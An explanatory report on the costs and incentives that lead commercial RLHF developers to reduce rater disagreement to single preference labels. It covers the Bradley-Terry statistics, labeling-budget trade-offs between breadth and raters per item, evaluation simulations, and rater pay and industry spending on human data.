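# Costs and incentives against keeping rater disagreement in commercial RLHF

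## How preference labels are collected, and what keeping disagreement would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A developer pays people, known as raters, annotators or labelers, to compare the model's responses. It uses their choices to build a second model that predicts which responses people will prefer, then trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI described the method in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba have since described their own versions.

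Raters often disagree about which response is better, and much of this disagreement isn't due to carelessness. Commercial developers still mostly reduce it to a single label or score. Their reasons are the cost of additional ratings, the way data vendors check and pay raters, the small training gains from more detailed labels, and the desire for a product that behaves the same way for everyone.

### From one choice to a trained model

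The unit of work is a comparison, in which a rater sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better response. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses the example of two models' answers to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem rhymes throughout and the other only loosely. There is no answer key, so the rater has to choose.

Developers collect preference labels in different ways. For a 2022 paper, Anthropic's raters chose between two replies in a live conversation and marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which ruled out ties. OpenAI had its InstructGPT raters rank four to nine responses at a time and encouraged them to record ties. Most of this detail is not used in training. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs in which one response is "chosen" and the other "rejected". In *Decoding Alignment*,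 Chalkidis (2025) audited the published documentation of six model families and traced how this detail was lost. OpenAI split its rankings into pairs and dropped the ties. Anthropic left out every comparison on which the rater had expressed only the weakest preference, then gave the rest equal weight. Meta kept some of the detail for Llama 2, using the stated degree of preference to push the scores of the two responses further apart.

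The developer uses the pairs to train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts it until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The developer then has the main model generate responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model towards the high scorers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the pairs themselves and leaves the score implicit. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes explicit an assumption behind both methods, that aggregating raters' answers recovers a true signal when they disagree.

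### What a 70 to 30 split turns into

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of winning, and if A's score is 2 points higher, A wins about 88 percent of the time.

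If 100 raters judge the same comparison and 70 choose A, training adjusts the score difference $d$ to make these labels as likely as possible, which means maximising $70 \ln \sigma(d) + 30 \ln(1-\sigma(d))$. The slope of that expression is $70 - 100\,\sigma(d)$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, so $d = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

Two very different crowds can choose A 70% of the time and produce labels and a score that look the same. In a divided crowd of 100 people, 70 would always choose A and 30 would always choose B. In an unsure crowd, all 100 lean slightly towards A and would each choose it seven times out of ten.

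Adding raters to a single comparison does not help distinguish a divided crowd, where 70 percent always prefer one response and 30 percent always prefer the other, from an unsure crowd, where each rater picks the first response 70 percent of the time. Two raters drawn at random agree 58 percent of the time in either crowd ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). A developer could tell the crowds apart by asking the same people twice, since members of the divided crowd would always repeat their answers and members of the unsure crowd would do so only 58 percent of the time. It could also link each person's answers across many comparisons and look for people who consistently take the same side. Both methods need a record of who gave which label, not just a vote count. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related formal result, due to Qin and colleagues, that nobody can recover the mix of rater types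 from pairwise choices alone and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. OpenAI had such rankings for InstructGPT before it split them into pairs.

The difference between the crowds matters because the last stage of training magnifies a small lead. Under the standard formulation, with a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the best attainable model multiplies its starting odds of A over B by $e^{d/\beta}$. For the 70 to 30 split, that factor is about 2.3 when $\beta$ is 1 and nearly 4,800 when $\beta$ is 0.1. At 0.1, a model that started with even odds would almost always give A. This does very little harm to the unsure crowd, where everyone slightly prefers A, but in the divided crowd 30 people in 100 would keep getting the response they had rejected.

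Unlike in the example, developers seldom have 100 labels on one comparison, and often they have only one. The reward model then arrives at something like 70 to 30 by averaging over similar comparisons, such as all those between a bare list and a response with a chatty introduction. The ambiguity is the same, but it is harder to notice when each comparison has only one label.

### Perspectivist labelling

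In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues contrast two ways of treating labels. Under what they call the longstanding paradigm, a developer collects labels from several people and aggregates them to capture an underlying correct answer, so disagreement is a defect in the data. Under the perspectivist paradigm, variation between people's labels is itself meaningful information. In RLHF, perspectivist labelling means collecting and keeping each rater's own judgment. This is a modest change to the database, which would hold a row for each rater and comparison, with a pseudonymous rater identifier, instead of a row for each comparison with its winner.

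Fleisig and colleagues' central claim is that disagreement can carry information. They cite earlier work in which models that captured disagreement performed better or were better calibrated, individual labels revealed minority views, and disagreement exposed badly specified tasks. They also reject the common inference that a rater whose labels are far from the average must be prejudiced or incompetent. Treating the average label as the truth makes such a rater "biased" by definition, but only in the statistical sense. A member of the community that a text concerns may understand it better than the other raters do, and in that case the average is wrong.

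Researchers in this literature all accept that some labels are better than others. Fleisig and colleagues note that a painting of a bird can reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish human label variation, which reflects real ambiguity or differing values, from annotation error, such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse. Their examples come from MultiPref, a public preference dataset. In one, the prompt asked for five blue cocktails, and two raters disagreed over whether a response that went straight to the recipes was better than one that opened with friendly remarks. In another, the prompt asked whether a language model would need a body to be sentient, and two raters split between a response that gave a flat no and one that called the question open. Citing work by Zhang and colleagues,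 they report disagreement in over 30 percent of the examples in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, and attribute under a quarter of those cases to pure error. Both datasets are public, and the figures may well be different for a vendor's commercial projects.

Some questions have two good answers, and *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. Picking a single winner would discard all but one of these acceptable responses.

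That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, about 65 percent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, roughly 80 percent of the prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study does establish that people accept several responses when the form allows it, which a forced choice conceals. But the further claim that the discarded responses express distinct cultural viewpoints has to rest on the participants' written justifications.

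Fleisig and colleagues themselves raise two complications. Demographic categories are a poor substitute for individual labels. In one study of hate speech, race helped predict who would disagree, but gender and education did not. Some disagreement also disappears when a better response is available. If one rater wants a response free of discrimination and another wants a short one, a short response free of discrimination may satisfy both.

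### Where disagreement disappears

Disagreement among raters can disappear at three points between a rater's opinion and the finished model, and the obstacle to keeping it is different at each point.

A developer may never observe disagreement when it collects labels, because if only one person judges each comparison, the dataset contains none, however divided the raters are. Xu and colleagues observe that the major public preference datasets have either a single rater for each item or a single consensus label. The obstacle is cost, since money spent on a second opinion about an old comparison could have bought a first opinion on a new one, and developers want breadth. Meta chose a simple two-way comparison for Llama 2 mainly because it let the company maximise the diversity of its prompts.

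When several people judge the same item, developers may remove the minority's answers before training starts, through a majority vote, a filter for outlying labels, or a meeting in which raters talk until they agree. Fleisig and colleagues cite findings that majority votes always discard the less popular opinion and that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white raters. Screening can also remove disagreement before labeling begins. OpenAI screened candidate labelers for InstructGPT partly on how well their judgments matched those of its own researchers. Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement in 2022, so a commercial laboratory can manage without that filter. Quality control is the obstacle to keeping disagreement. Developers must guard against spam and inattention, and agreement is a cheap test that vendors can also use to decide whom to pay and keep. Fleisig and colleagues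 concede that perspectivist methods will see limited use until developers have other ways to maintain quality.

Labels that still disagree after collection and checking are usually pooled, and standard training fits one score to all of them. *PEBS* (2026), a proposal for correcting reward models rater by rater, describes how the usual objective drops the index of who gave each label and so fits an average rater who matches no actual person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that the formula assumes all raters share a single preference mechanism, and that ignoring their differences can bias the scores. Developers have little incentive at this stage to keep raters separate in training, because the extra work helps them only if benchmark results improve or if they have some use for more than one answer in a product they want to behave consistently.

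Keeping individual labels doesn't change the trained model if the training code averages them, and a reward model with a separate term for each rater is useless if only majority labels were kept. A developer that wanted to use disagreement to train a better model would therefore have to buy the extra judgments, stop its vendor from cleaning the disagreement out of them, and rewrite the training step, all before seeing any return.

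### What outsiders know about commercial pipelines

The most detailed accounts of how companies collect preference labels date from 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the documentation of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and found high-quality answers only for GPT, Claude and Llama, and only in their early papers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI disclosed that it used some 40 contractors, hired through the freelance platform Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, with about half of them in Southeast Asia. Later reports focus on benchmarks and new capabilities. The documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 don't make clear whether or how the companies use human preference data. Meta acknowledged with Llama 3 that models had generated most of its training data for this stage.

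*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40. Part of the fall may come from a stricter test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new, but that is a less convincing explanation for the low scores on training inputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 points on the 34 indicators in that group, which cover the instructions data workers receive and their pay and protections.

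Open datasets provide some of the missing information about how preference labels are collected. Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons with its 2022 paper. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of this stage of training, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the best example of human preference data published together with its method. HelpSteer2 now includes individual raters' labels. It is unclear how closely these datasets resemble the data that laboratories buy. Lambert adds that vendor contracts often restrict publication, and that laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private.

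The best evidence of current practice comes from leaks and workers. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) used internal documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian summary of that investigation, a contractor states in one sentence what the user wanted, compares four responses, scores each from 1 to 7 and justifies the choice in writing. This format is very similar to the one OpenAI published for InstructGPT four years earlier. The summary covers one contractor's work on one conversation, so it is unclear whether a second contractor ever judges the same one.

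*OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, an International Business Times Australia article that also relies on 404 Media, which published Cox's report, reports that some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. It also quotes a person who had trained models for several firms and admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response. In a dataset, that person's labels would look much like real disagreement.

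Other workers describe their working conditions. A former rater, writing in SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, never learned which company's model was being tested and found the time limits too short for careful work. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report based on American data workers' accounts, lists unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure among their complaints. These accounts come from people who chose to speak and who each saw only part of a project. They are good evidence about deadlines and instructions, but poor evidence about what a developer does with the labels afterwards.

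Nearly all of this omits how many people judge each comparison, which determines whether a developer can observe disagreement. None of Chalkidis's ten questions and none of the index's 100 indicators specifically covers that number.

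## How many raters each comparison needs under a fixed budget

A developer can spend a labeling budget on more comparisons or on more opinions about each comparison. If $N$ is the number of distinct comparisons, $K$ the number of raters who judge each one and $c$ the cost of a label, the budget is

$$B = N \times K \times c$$

If the developer can afford 30,000 labels, it can collect one for each of 30,000 comparisons or three for each of 10,000. More comparisons are usually more useful for finding out which of two models is better, while more raters per comparison are more useful for measuring how much people disagree.

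### What a few raters reveal

Suppose 70 percent of the rater population prefers response A, 30 percent prefers B, and the developer draws raters at random. With three raters, the chance that all agree is $0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.37$, so the comparison looks uncontested more than a third of the time. The chance that at least two of the three choose B is $3 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$, so a majority vote returns the minority's answer 22 percent of the time. A single rater would return it 30 percent of the time. Using three raters instead of one therefore triples the cost but prevents only a little over a quarter of these reversals.

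The share of raters who choose A is also a poor estimate of the true share when $K$ is small. If every comparison splits 70 to 30, the standard error, or typical size of the estimation error, is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / K}$. The table shows what 30,000 labels yield at several values of $K$ for the same split.

| Raters per comparison | Comparisons | All raters agree | Minority answer wins the vote | Standard error of the share |
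|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | always | 30% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 37% | 22% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 17% | 16% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 3% | 5%, plus 10% ties | 0.14 |
| 25 | 1,200 | under 0.1% | 2% | 0.09 |

Even ten raters give only a rough estimate of the share on one comparison. Estimating it to within ten percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 80 raters, and 30,000 labels would then cover only 375 comparisons.

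Measuring disagreement across a class of comparisons is much cheaper than measuring it for each comparison. If a developer bought two labels on each of 15,000 comparisons where raters split 70 to 30, it could estimate the 42 percent rate at which two raters disagree to within one percentage point. It would still know very little about any individual comparison, but it could tell which kinds of prompt divide people.

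### OpenAI's choice in 2020

OpenAI faced this trade-off when it trained models to summarise Reddit posts, an early RLHF project described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). Raters agreed with one another 72 percent of the time. For comparisons that enough raters had judged, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison, to maximise throughput.

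The decision is easy to understand. Adding a second and third label tripled the price of a comparison and raised agreement with the researchers by five percentage points, but the researchers often disagreed among themselves. On one subset of the task, they agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time, plus or minus four points.

The five-point gain also does not show whether the outvoted raters were wrong. Suppose that on every comparison 83 percent of people preferred one summary, and that raters and researchers came from the same population. Two people would then agree 72 percent of the time ($0.83^2 + 0.17^2$), and the majority of three raters would agree with a researcher 78 percent of the time, very close to what OpenAI observed. The results are the same whether the other 17 percent made mistakes or had different tastes.

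Each rater on the project got about 10 to 20 percent of their questions from a shared pool, which the team used to check agreement and to show raters where they differed. A pool like this is big enough to estimate how often raters disagree, but OpenAI wanted it for quality control. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the task was to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and the company trained its raters to match those judgments. It also dismissed the lowest performers. However, leaving out data from workers with low agreement did not help, perhaps because their labels contained useful information or because the loss of data cancelled out any gain in quality.

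This is the clearest published account of a developer weighing $K$ against $N$, but it is six years old and covers a single summarisation project.

### The statistical case for breadth

Suppose a developer wants an average over comparisons, such as how often its new model beats the old one. The result is uncertain for two reasons. Some comparisons favour the new model more than others, which contributes a variance of $\sigma_b^2$, and raters differ on the same comparison, which contributes $\sigma_w^2$. The variance of the average is

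$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{NK}$$

The budget fixes $NK$, so the second term is the same however the developer divides the labels. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows. One rater per comparison is therefore best for this purpose, as long as new comparisons cost nothing to produce and each label comes from a freshly drawn rater.

Experiments with real ratings support the same conclusion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested how often a repeated human evaluation would rank systems in the same order. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per item than with two ratings per item on half as many documents. The dataset had only three ratings for each item, so the experiment provides little evidence about using ten or twenty.

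Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a similar result in *Don't Label Twice* for choosing the more accurate of two binary classifiers, programs that pick one of two answers. A reward model acts as a binary classifier when it chooses between two responses. In the proof, a tester collects $m$ labels per item, treats the majority vote as the correct answer, and picks the classifier that matches it more often. With a large enough budget, the tester is most likely to pick the better classifier when $m = 1$.

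The case of three labels shows why. Let $q$ be the chance that one rater gives the correct label and $\epsilon$ the true difference in accuracy. Each item then favours the better classifier by $(2q-1)\epsilon$ on average. A vote of three raises the chance of a correct label from $q$ to $3q^2 - 2q^3$, which multiplies this advantage by

$$1 + 2q(1-q)$$

The factor is 1.42 for $q = 0.7$ and can never exceed 1.5. If the tester instead labels three times as many items, the noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. This shortcut relies on a loose bound, so Dorner and Hardt prove the theorem with a sharper one from large deviations theory. They also searched nearly five billion combinations of settings for smaller budgets, and a single label per item was consistently best.

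The theorem needs several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for preference data:

- The correct answer is whatever most of the rater population would say, and each rater is more likely than not to give it. For a comparison that splits 70 to 30, the 30 percent are wrong by definition.
- Raters' mistakes must not systematically favour the worse classifier. If hurried raters tend to pick the longer response and one of the reward models has the same bias, single labels will reward that model for its errors. A majority vote could fix this, provided that most raters still get each item right.
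- Items without labels must be cheap. This is plausible when a developer has a stock of prompts and can generate responses automatically. It is less plausible for Anthropic's 2022 format, in which the rater had to hold a conversation before there was anything to compare.
- The tester only wants to know which classifier is better. Measuring the accuracy of one classifier precisely is a different problem, and Dorner and Hardt list it as an exception.

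They call it a myth that one label is enough for understanding how people disagree. They recommend collecting several labels per item for a small sample when designing a benchmark, then one label per item at scale. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also interprets the theorem narrowly, as a result for sufficiently large budgets and a particular kind of binary comparison.

So the theorem strongly supports a developer who has already decided that the majority is right and wants to rank reward models by that standard, but it isn't a reason to decide that the majority is right.

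### When the test measures the spread of opinion

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the same budget problem without assuming that only the majority's answer is worth measuring. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research blog post about their study, Korn and Welty (2026) compare breadth to asking 1,000 people to try one restaurant meal each, and depth to asking 20 people to try the same 50 meals.

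The study used datasets in which several people had judged each item:

- DICES contains 350 conversations with chatbots, which 123 raters judged for safety.
- Toxicity contains 107,620 social media comments and labels from 17,280 raters.
- D3code contains 4,554 items that raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.
- Jobs contains 2,000 tweets about work, with five raters for each tweet.

None of these datasets has enough raters per item to test every budget directly, so the researchers built a simulator, which Pandita and Homan (2026) describe in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*. It fits a statistical model to a dataset's labels, then draws simulated labels for $N$ items with $K$ raters each. It draws the answers of an ideal model A from the same distribution as the raters' labels, and those of a worse model B from that distribution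 mixed with noise. It then checks whether a significance test detects that A is better. The researchers repeated this for budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and for $K$ from 1 to 500.

The best number of raters per item, $K$, depended heavily on the metric. Accuracy counts how often the raters' most common label matches a model's most common answer. On four of the five label sets (the study used two questions from Jobs), it did best with one or two raters per item. Total variation, which compares the full shares of labels, did best with 40 to 240.

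A small example shows why the metrics behave so differently. Suppose that raters favor the first response 70 to 30, model A reproduces this split exactly, and model B splits 60 to 40. When $K$ is 1, accuracy can tell the models apart, because A matches a random rater 58 percent of the time and B only 54 percent. With 100 raters and 100 answers from each model, the majority vote nearly always goes to the first response for the raters and both models, so accuracy can no longer tell the models apart because voting discards the size of the split.

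Comparing shares has the opposite problem. With one label and one answer from each model, model A's share differs from the raters' share by 0.42 on average and model B's by 0.46, mostly by chance. With 100 labels and 100 answers from each model, the average differences fall to about 0.05 and 0.10. A metric that uses the whole distribution therefore needs enough raters to estimate that distribution.

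According to Korn and Welty, the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and reliable results that reflect the range of opinion often need more than ten. They add that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough if the tester picks the right metric and number of raters per item ($K$). Pandita and Homan trace the custom of three to five labels per item to a 2008 study of training data, which is an odd basis for designing tests.

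The claim about 1,000 labels is less secure than the claim about ten raters. The best result for DICES under total variation used 500 labels with 80 raters per item, or about six conversations. For one of the Jobs questions, it used 250 labels with 240 raters, or a single tweet. Nobody would trust a benchmark with one item, but so few items can be enough in the simulator because the noise makes model B worse by a similar amount on every item. A real model may be better at medical questions and worse at jokes. The Jobs result also extrapolates from five real labels per tweet to 240 simulated ones.

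The gap between the models was also large, with noise making up 30 percent of model B's distribution in the results above. Pandita and Homan report that in related simulations with numerical ratings and smaller gaps, a test of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels, to reach significance. These objections undermine the exact optimum but not the case for more than ten raters, since a handful of people represent a split poorly.

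### Raters who label more than one item

The *Forest vs Tree* simulator treats every label as if it came from a new person. Real raters label many items and bring their habits to all of them, so their labels are not fully independent. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (May 2026) resampled real labels instead of using a fitted model, keeping each rater's identity where the data allowed it.

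They used three sampling schemes. In the first, every sampled rater labels every sampled item, which is possible with DICES because all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. The second picks raters separately for each item, so it doesn't preserve individual raters' habits across items. The third follows the structure of the Toxicity data, where the same raters labeled all 20 comments in a batch.

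For each study, the table gives a number of raters and then a budget in labels. The budget is the smallest that could detect the worse model, and the number of raters is the one that gave the clearest result at that budget. The follow-up replaced total variation with mean absolute error, which measures nearly the same thing. The follow-up's figures come from the first scheme for DICES, the second for D3code and the third for Toxicity.

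| Dataset | Accuracy, simulated labels | Shares, simulated labels | Accuracy, resampled labels | Shares, resampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1 rater (1,000) | 80 raters (500) | 40 raters (5,000) | 100 raters (1,000) |
| D3code | 2 raters (2,500) | 140 raters (1,000) | 100 raters (10,000) | 100 raters (1,000) |
| Toxicity | 1 rater (2,500) | 120 raters (1,000) | 1 rater (2,500) | 20 raters (1,000) |

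The procedure needed more raters when it accounted for their individual habits. For mean absolute error, the best $K$ rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity. The follow-up tested no value above 100, so the true optimum may be higher where the table shows 100.

The rule that accuracy favours breadth holds for Toxicity but, more surprisingly, fails for DICES and D3code, where the best results needed 40 and 100 raters. Part of the explanation for DICES may be that one rater per item in the first scheme means a single person labels the entire test, so the result depends on that person's habits. In Dorner and Hardt's theorem, each item gets its own randomly chosen rater. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the optimum for DICES stayed at 40 when the procedure picked new raters for each conversation.

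Small differences between models still take many labels to detect. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues reduced the noise in the worse model from 30 to 20 percent, accuracy on DICES under the first scheme did not reach significance at any budget up to 50,000 labels. They also concede that drawing repeatedly from a small group of raters is a poor substitute for hiring a large one. They had only three datasets to work with because few public datasets identify raters.

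### What carries over to training

All of this concerns evaluation, but most preference labels are used for training. A reward model can average over similar comparisons, so each label doesn't have to be as reliable as it does in a test.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a share $p$ of raters prefers A, each label carries information about the score difference in proportion to $p(1-p)$, whether it is the first label or the fifth. But a fifth label only improves the estimate for that one comparison, while a first label on a new comparison is just as informative and also covers a new prompt. For an ordinary reward model, labeling more comparisons is therefore a sensible default over adding raters to each one.

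Results from training experiments are more mixed. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of error to the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits. As the error grew, relabeling old examples became more valuable relative to buying new ones. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues that found the same pattern for some decision-tree learners. They also cite a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, closer to RLHF, that found the opposite when fine-tuning language models with realistic amounts of label noise. *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (2023) reports that models can reach their best performance with fewer labels per example than the full dataset provides.

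If a developer already has several labels for a comparison, voting is often the wrong way to use them. Wei and colleagues found that when disagreement is common, treating each label as a separate training example works better than aggregating them. Cheng and colleagues found the same for models that fit the data well, but warned that voting is more robust when the model's assumptions about how people choose are wrong. This is probably true of Bradley-Terry when raters are divided.

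The argument for ten or more raters carries over only if the developer wants something other than an average score. A model that predicts how raters will split on a comparison can learn from one label per comparison by pooling similar comparisons, but testing its prediction for a particular comparison requires many labels on that comparison. A model of individual raters needs many labels from each person, but those labels can come from comparisons that nobody else judged. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* cites recent work by Kohli in which the useful number of labels per item was different for matching the distribution of opinion than for ranking items by uncertainty.

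Training on many comparisons with few labels each can therefore still preserve disagreement, at least in principle, and the extra expense comes from labeling the test set repeatedly. Ten labels on each of 500 test comparisons would have meant 5,000 labels, compared with 1.6 million for ten on each of the roughly 160,000 comparisons that Anthropic released with its 2022 paper.

### Saving money by skipping likely dissenters

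A company that pays for several raters has an incentive to avoid labels that won't change the result. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict which raters will disagree with the majority and cancel their assignments before they do the work. They tested it on computer vision questions, such as whether the object in a picture is a pedestrian.

Contested comparisons are the most expensive to settle by majority vote because they need more raters. If each rater has a 10 percent chance of giving the minority answer, three raters produce the wrong majority less than 3 percent of the time. If the chance is 30 percent, it takes about 15 raters to bring the error down to 5 percent.

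To reduce the cost, Liao and colleagues estimate the risk that a given worker will end up in the minority on a given task. Ambiguous images, differences in workers' skill, and fatigue during a shift all raise the risk. Their system cancels an assignment if the risk is above a threshold, and updates its estimates as new answers arrive. In simulations using records of over 200,000 tasks, it cancelled more than 35 percent of the repeated assignments and preserved more than 99.9 percent of the majority labels.

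This is a good result for identifying pedestrians, but in preference data the same procedure would distort the split between raters. Suppose it cancelled half of the raters who would choose the minority response and wrongly cancelled a tenth of the others. On a 70 to 30 comparison, it would save 22 percent of the labels, and the remaining raters would split 81 to 19. The majority response would stay the same, so a developer that checked only majority labels would see no loss.

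Liao and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement may be informative, but they measure redundancy only against the majority label. They also note that the policy may cancel nearly all the tasks of a worker whose skill is consistently low. In preference data, a careful rater who usually sides with the 30 percent minority could lose work in the same way.

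## What each extra rater costs a developer

The cost of a label, $c$ in the budget formula, depends on how long a judgment takes, what the rater earns and how much of the developer's payment the vendor keeps. If a judgment takes $m$ minutes, the rater earns $w$ an hour and the vendor passes on a share $s$ of what it charges, then

$$c = \frac{m}{60} \times \frac{w}{s}$$

### The price of one judgment

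A rater who earns $16 an hour and spends 15 minutes on a comparison costs $4 in pay, so ten raters cost $40. The $16 wage comes from Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. In late 2025 it ended a Meta project that paid $21 an hour and offered workers a nearly identical one starting at $16, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*, which relays Business Insider's reporting. A Communications Workers of America survey of 160 American data workers found a similar median wage of $15. Some generalist jobs pay much more. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour, but it asks for a degree and the work includes writing research questions as well as evaluation materials.

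The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports an average rate of $111 an hour for specialists, taken from Mercor's page for experts. At that rate, a 15-minute judgment costs about $28 and ten cost about $278. Mercor's home page gave an average of $90 in November 2026, while its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that it was around $125. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports hourly offers of up to $400 for attorneys and $120 for software engineers. Ten attorneys at the top rate would cost $1,000 for one 15-minute comparison.

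The 15-minute figure is an assumption. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier study in which an evaluation took about three minutes. Three minutes is plausible for choosing between two short answers, and 15 is plausible for Project Lily's four scores and written justification. Scoring four responses also produces up to six pairs, so each pair costs less than the whole task.

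Developers pay vendors roughly 40 to 65 percent more than the raters receive. Sacra, which analyses private companies, estimates that Mercor pays contractors 60 to 70 percent of its gross revenue. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), a post on Mercor's engineering blog, reports payouts of over $2 million a day and annualized revenue of over $1 billion, which implies that contractors receive about 73 percent. The table assumes 70 percent, although vendors of generalist labor may keep a different share.

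| Time and hourly pay | One judgment, pay only | Ten judgments, pay only | Ten judgments, with vendor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes at $16 | $0.80 | $8 | $11 |
| 15 minutes at $16 | $4.00 | $40 | $57 |
| 3 minutes at $111 | $5.55 | $56 | $79 |
| 15 minutes at $111 | $27.75 | $278 | $396 |

Lambert gives a similar range in the September 2026 version of his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He estimates that one piece of human preference data costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt.

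### Advertised rates and received pay

Most of these specialist rates come from advertisements or vendors, and workers often receive less. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle about a company that promised Swedish-speaking labelers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 26 percent of workers spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the survey's median of 29 paid hours at $15 who also waited eight hours unpaid would average less than $12 an hour across all 37 hours.

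Some raters also work without recording their time. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, describes a television writer who turned off Mercor's time tracker while reading instructions so that he would seem faster. When he exceeded the time limit, he finished the task for free. This makes a judgment cheaper for the developer, but recorded times are then shorter than the time careful work takes.

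Pay for the same kind of work also differs widely between vendors. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared job advertisements from November and early December 2026. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to American residents, the median advertised pay was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The jobs may not be equally difficult, but a developer that budgets with an industry average could estimate costs several times too high or too low.

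### Total spending on human data

According to a widely cited figure, each leading laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on human data. Perrigo (2025), in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*, a TIME article, attributes the figure to Garrett Lord, chief executive of Handshake. Handshake sells such data, so Lord had an interest in a large number, and the article gives no calculation for it. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, a recruiting company's blog post, repeats the figure but attributes it to a TIME investigation without mentioning Lord.

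Vendors' revenues suggest the order of magnitude is right. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026, and Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue. *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that spending exceeds $10 billion a year, mostly by about five companies, but notes that no good statistics exist. If five companies paid nearly all of it, they would spend close to $2 billion each. All these totals include worked solutions, difficult prompts, grading criteria and other data as well as preference labels.

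Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, compared spending on labeling with spending on computation. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. This total was about 3.1 times the reported computing costs of the final training runs for models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

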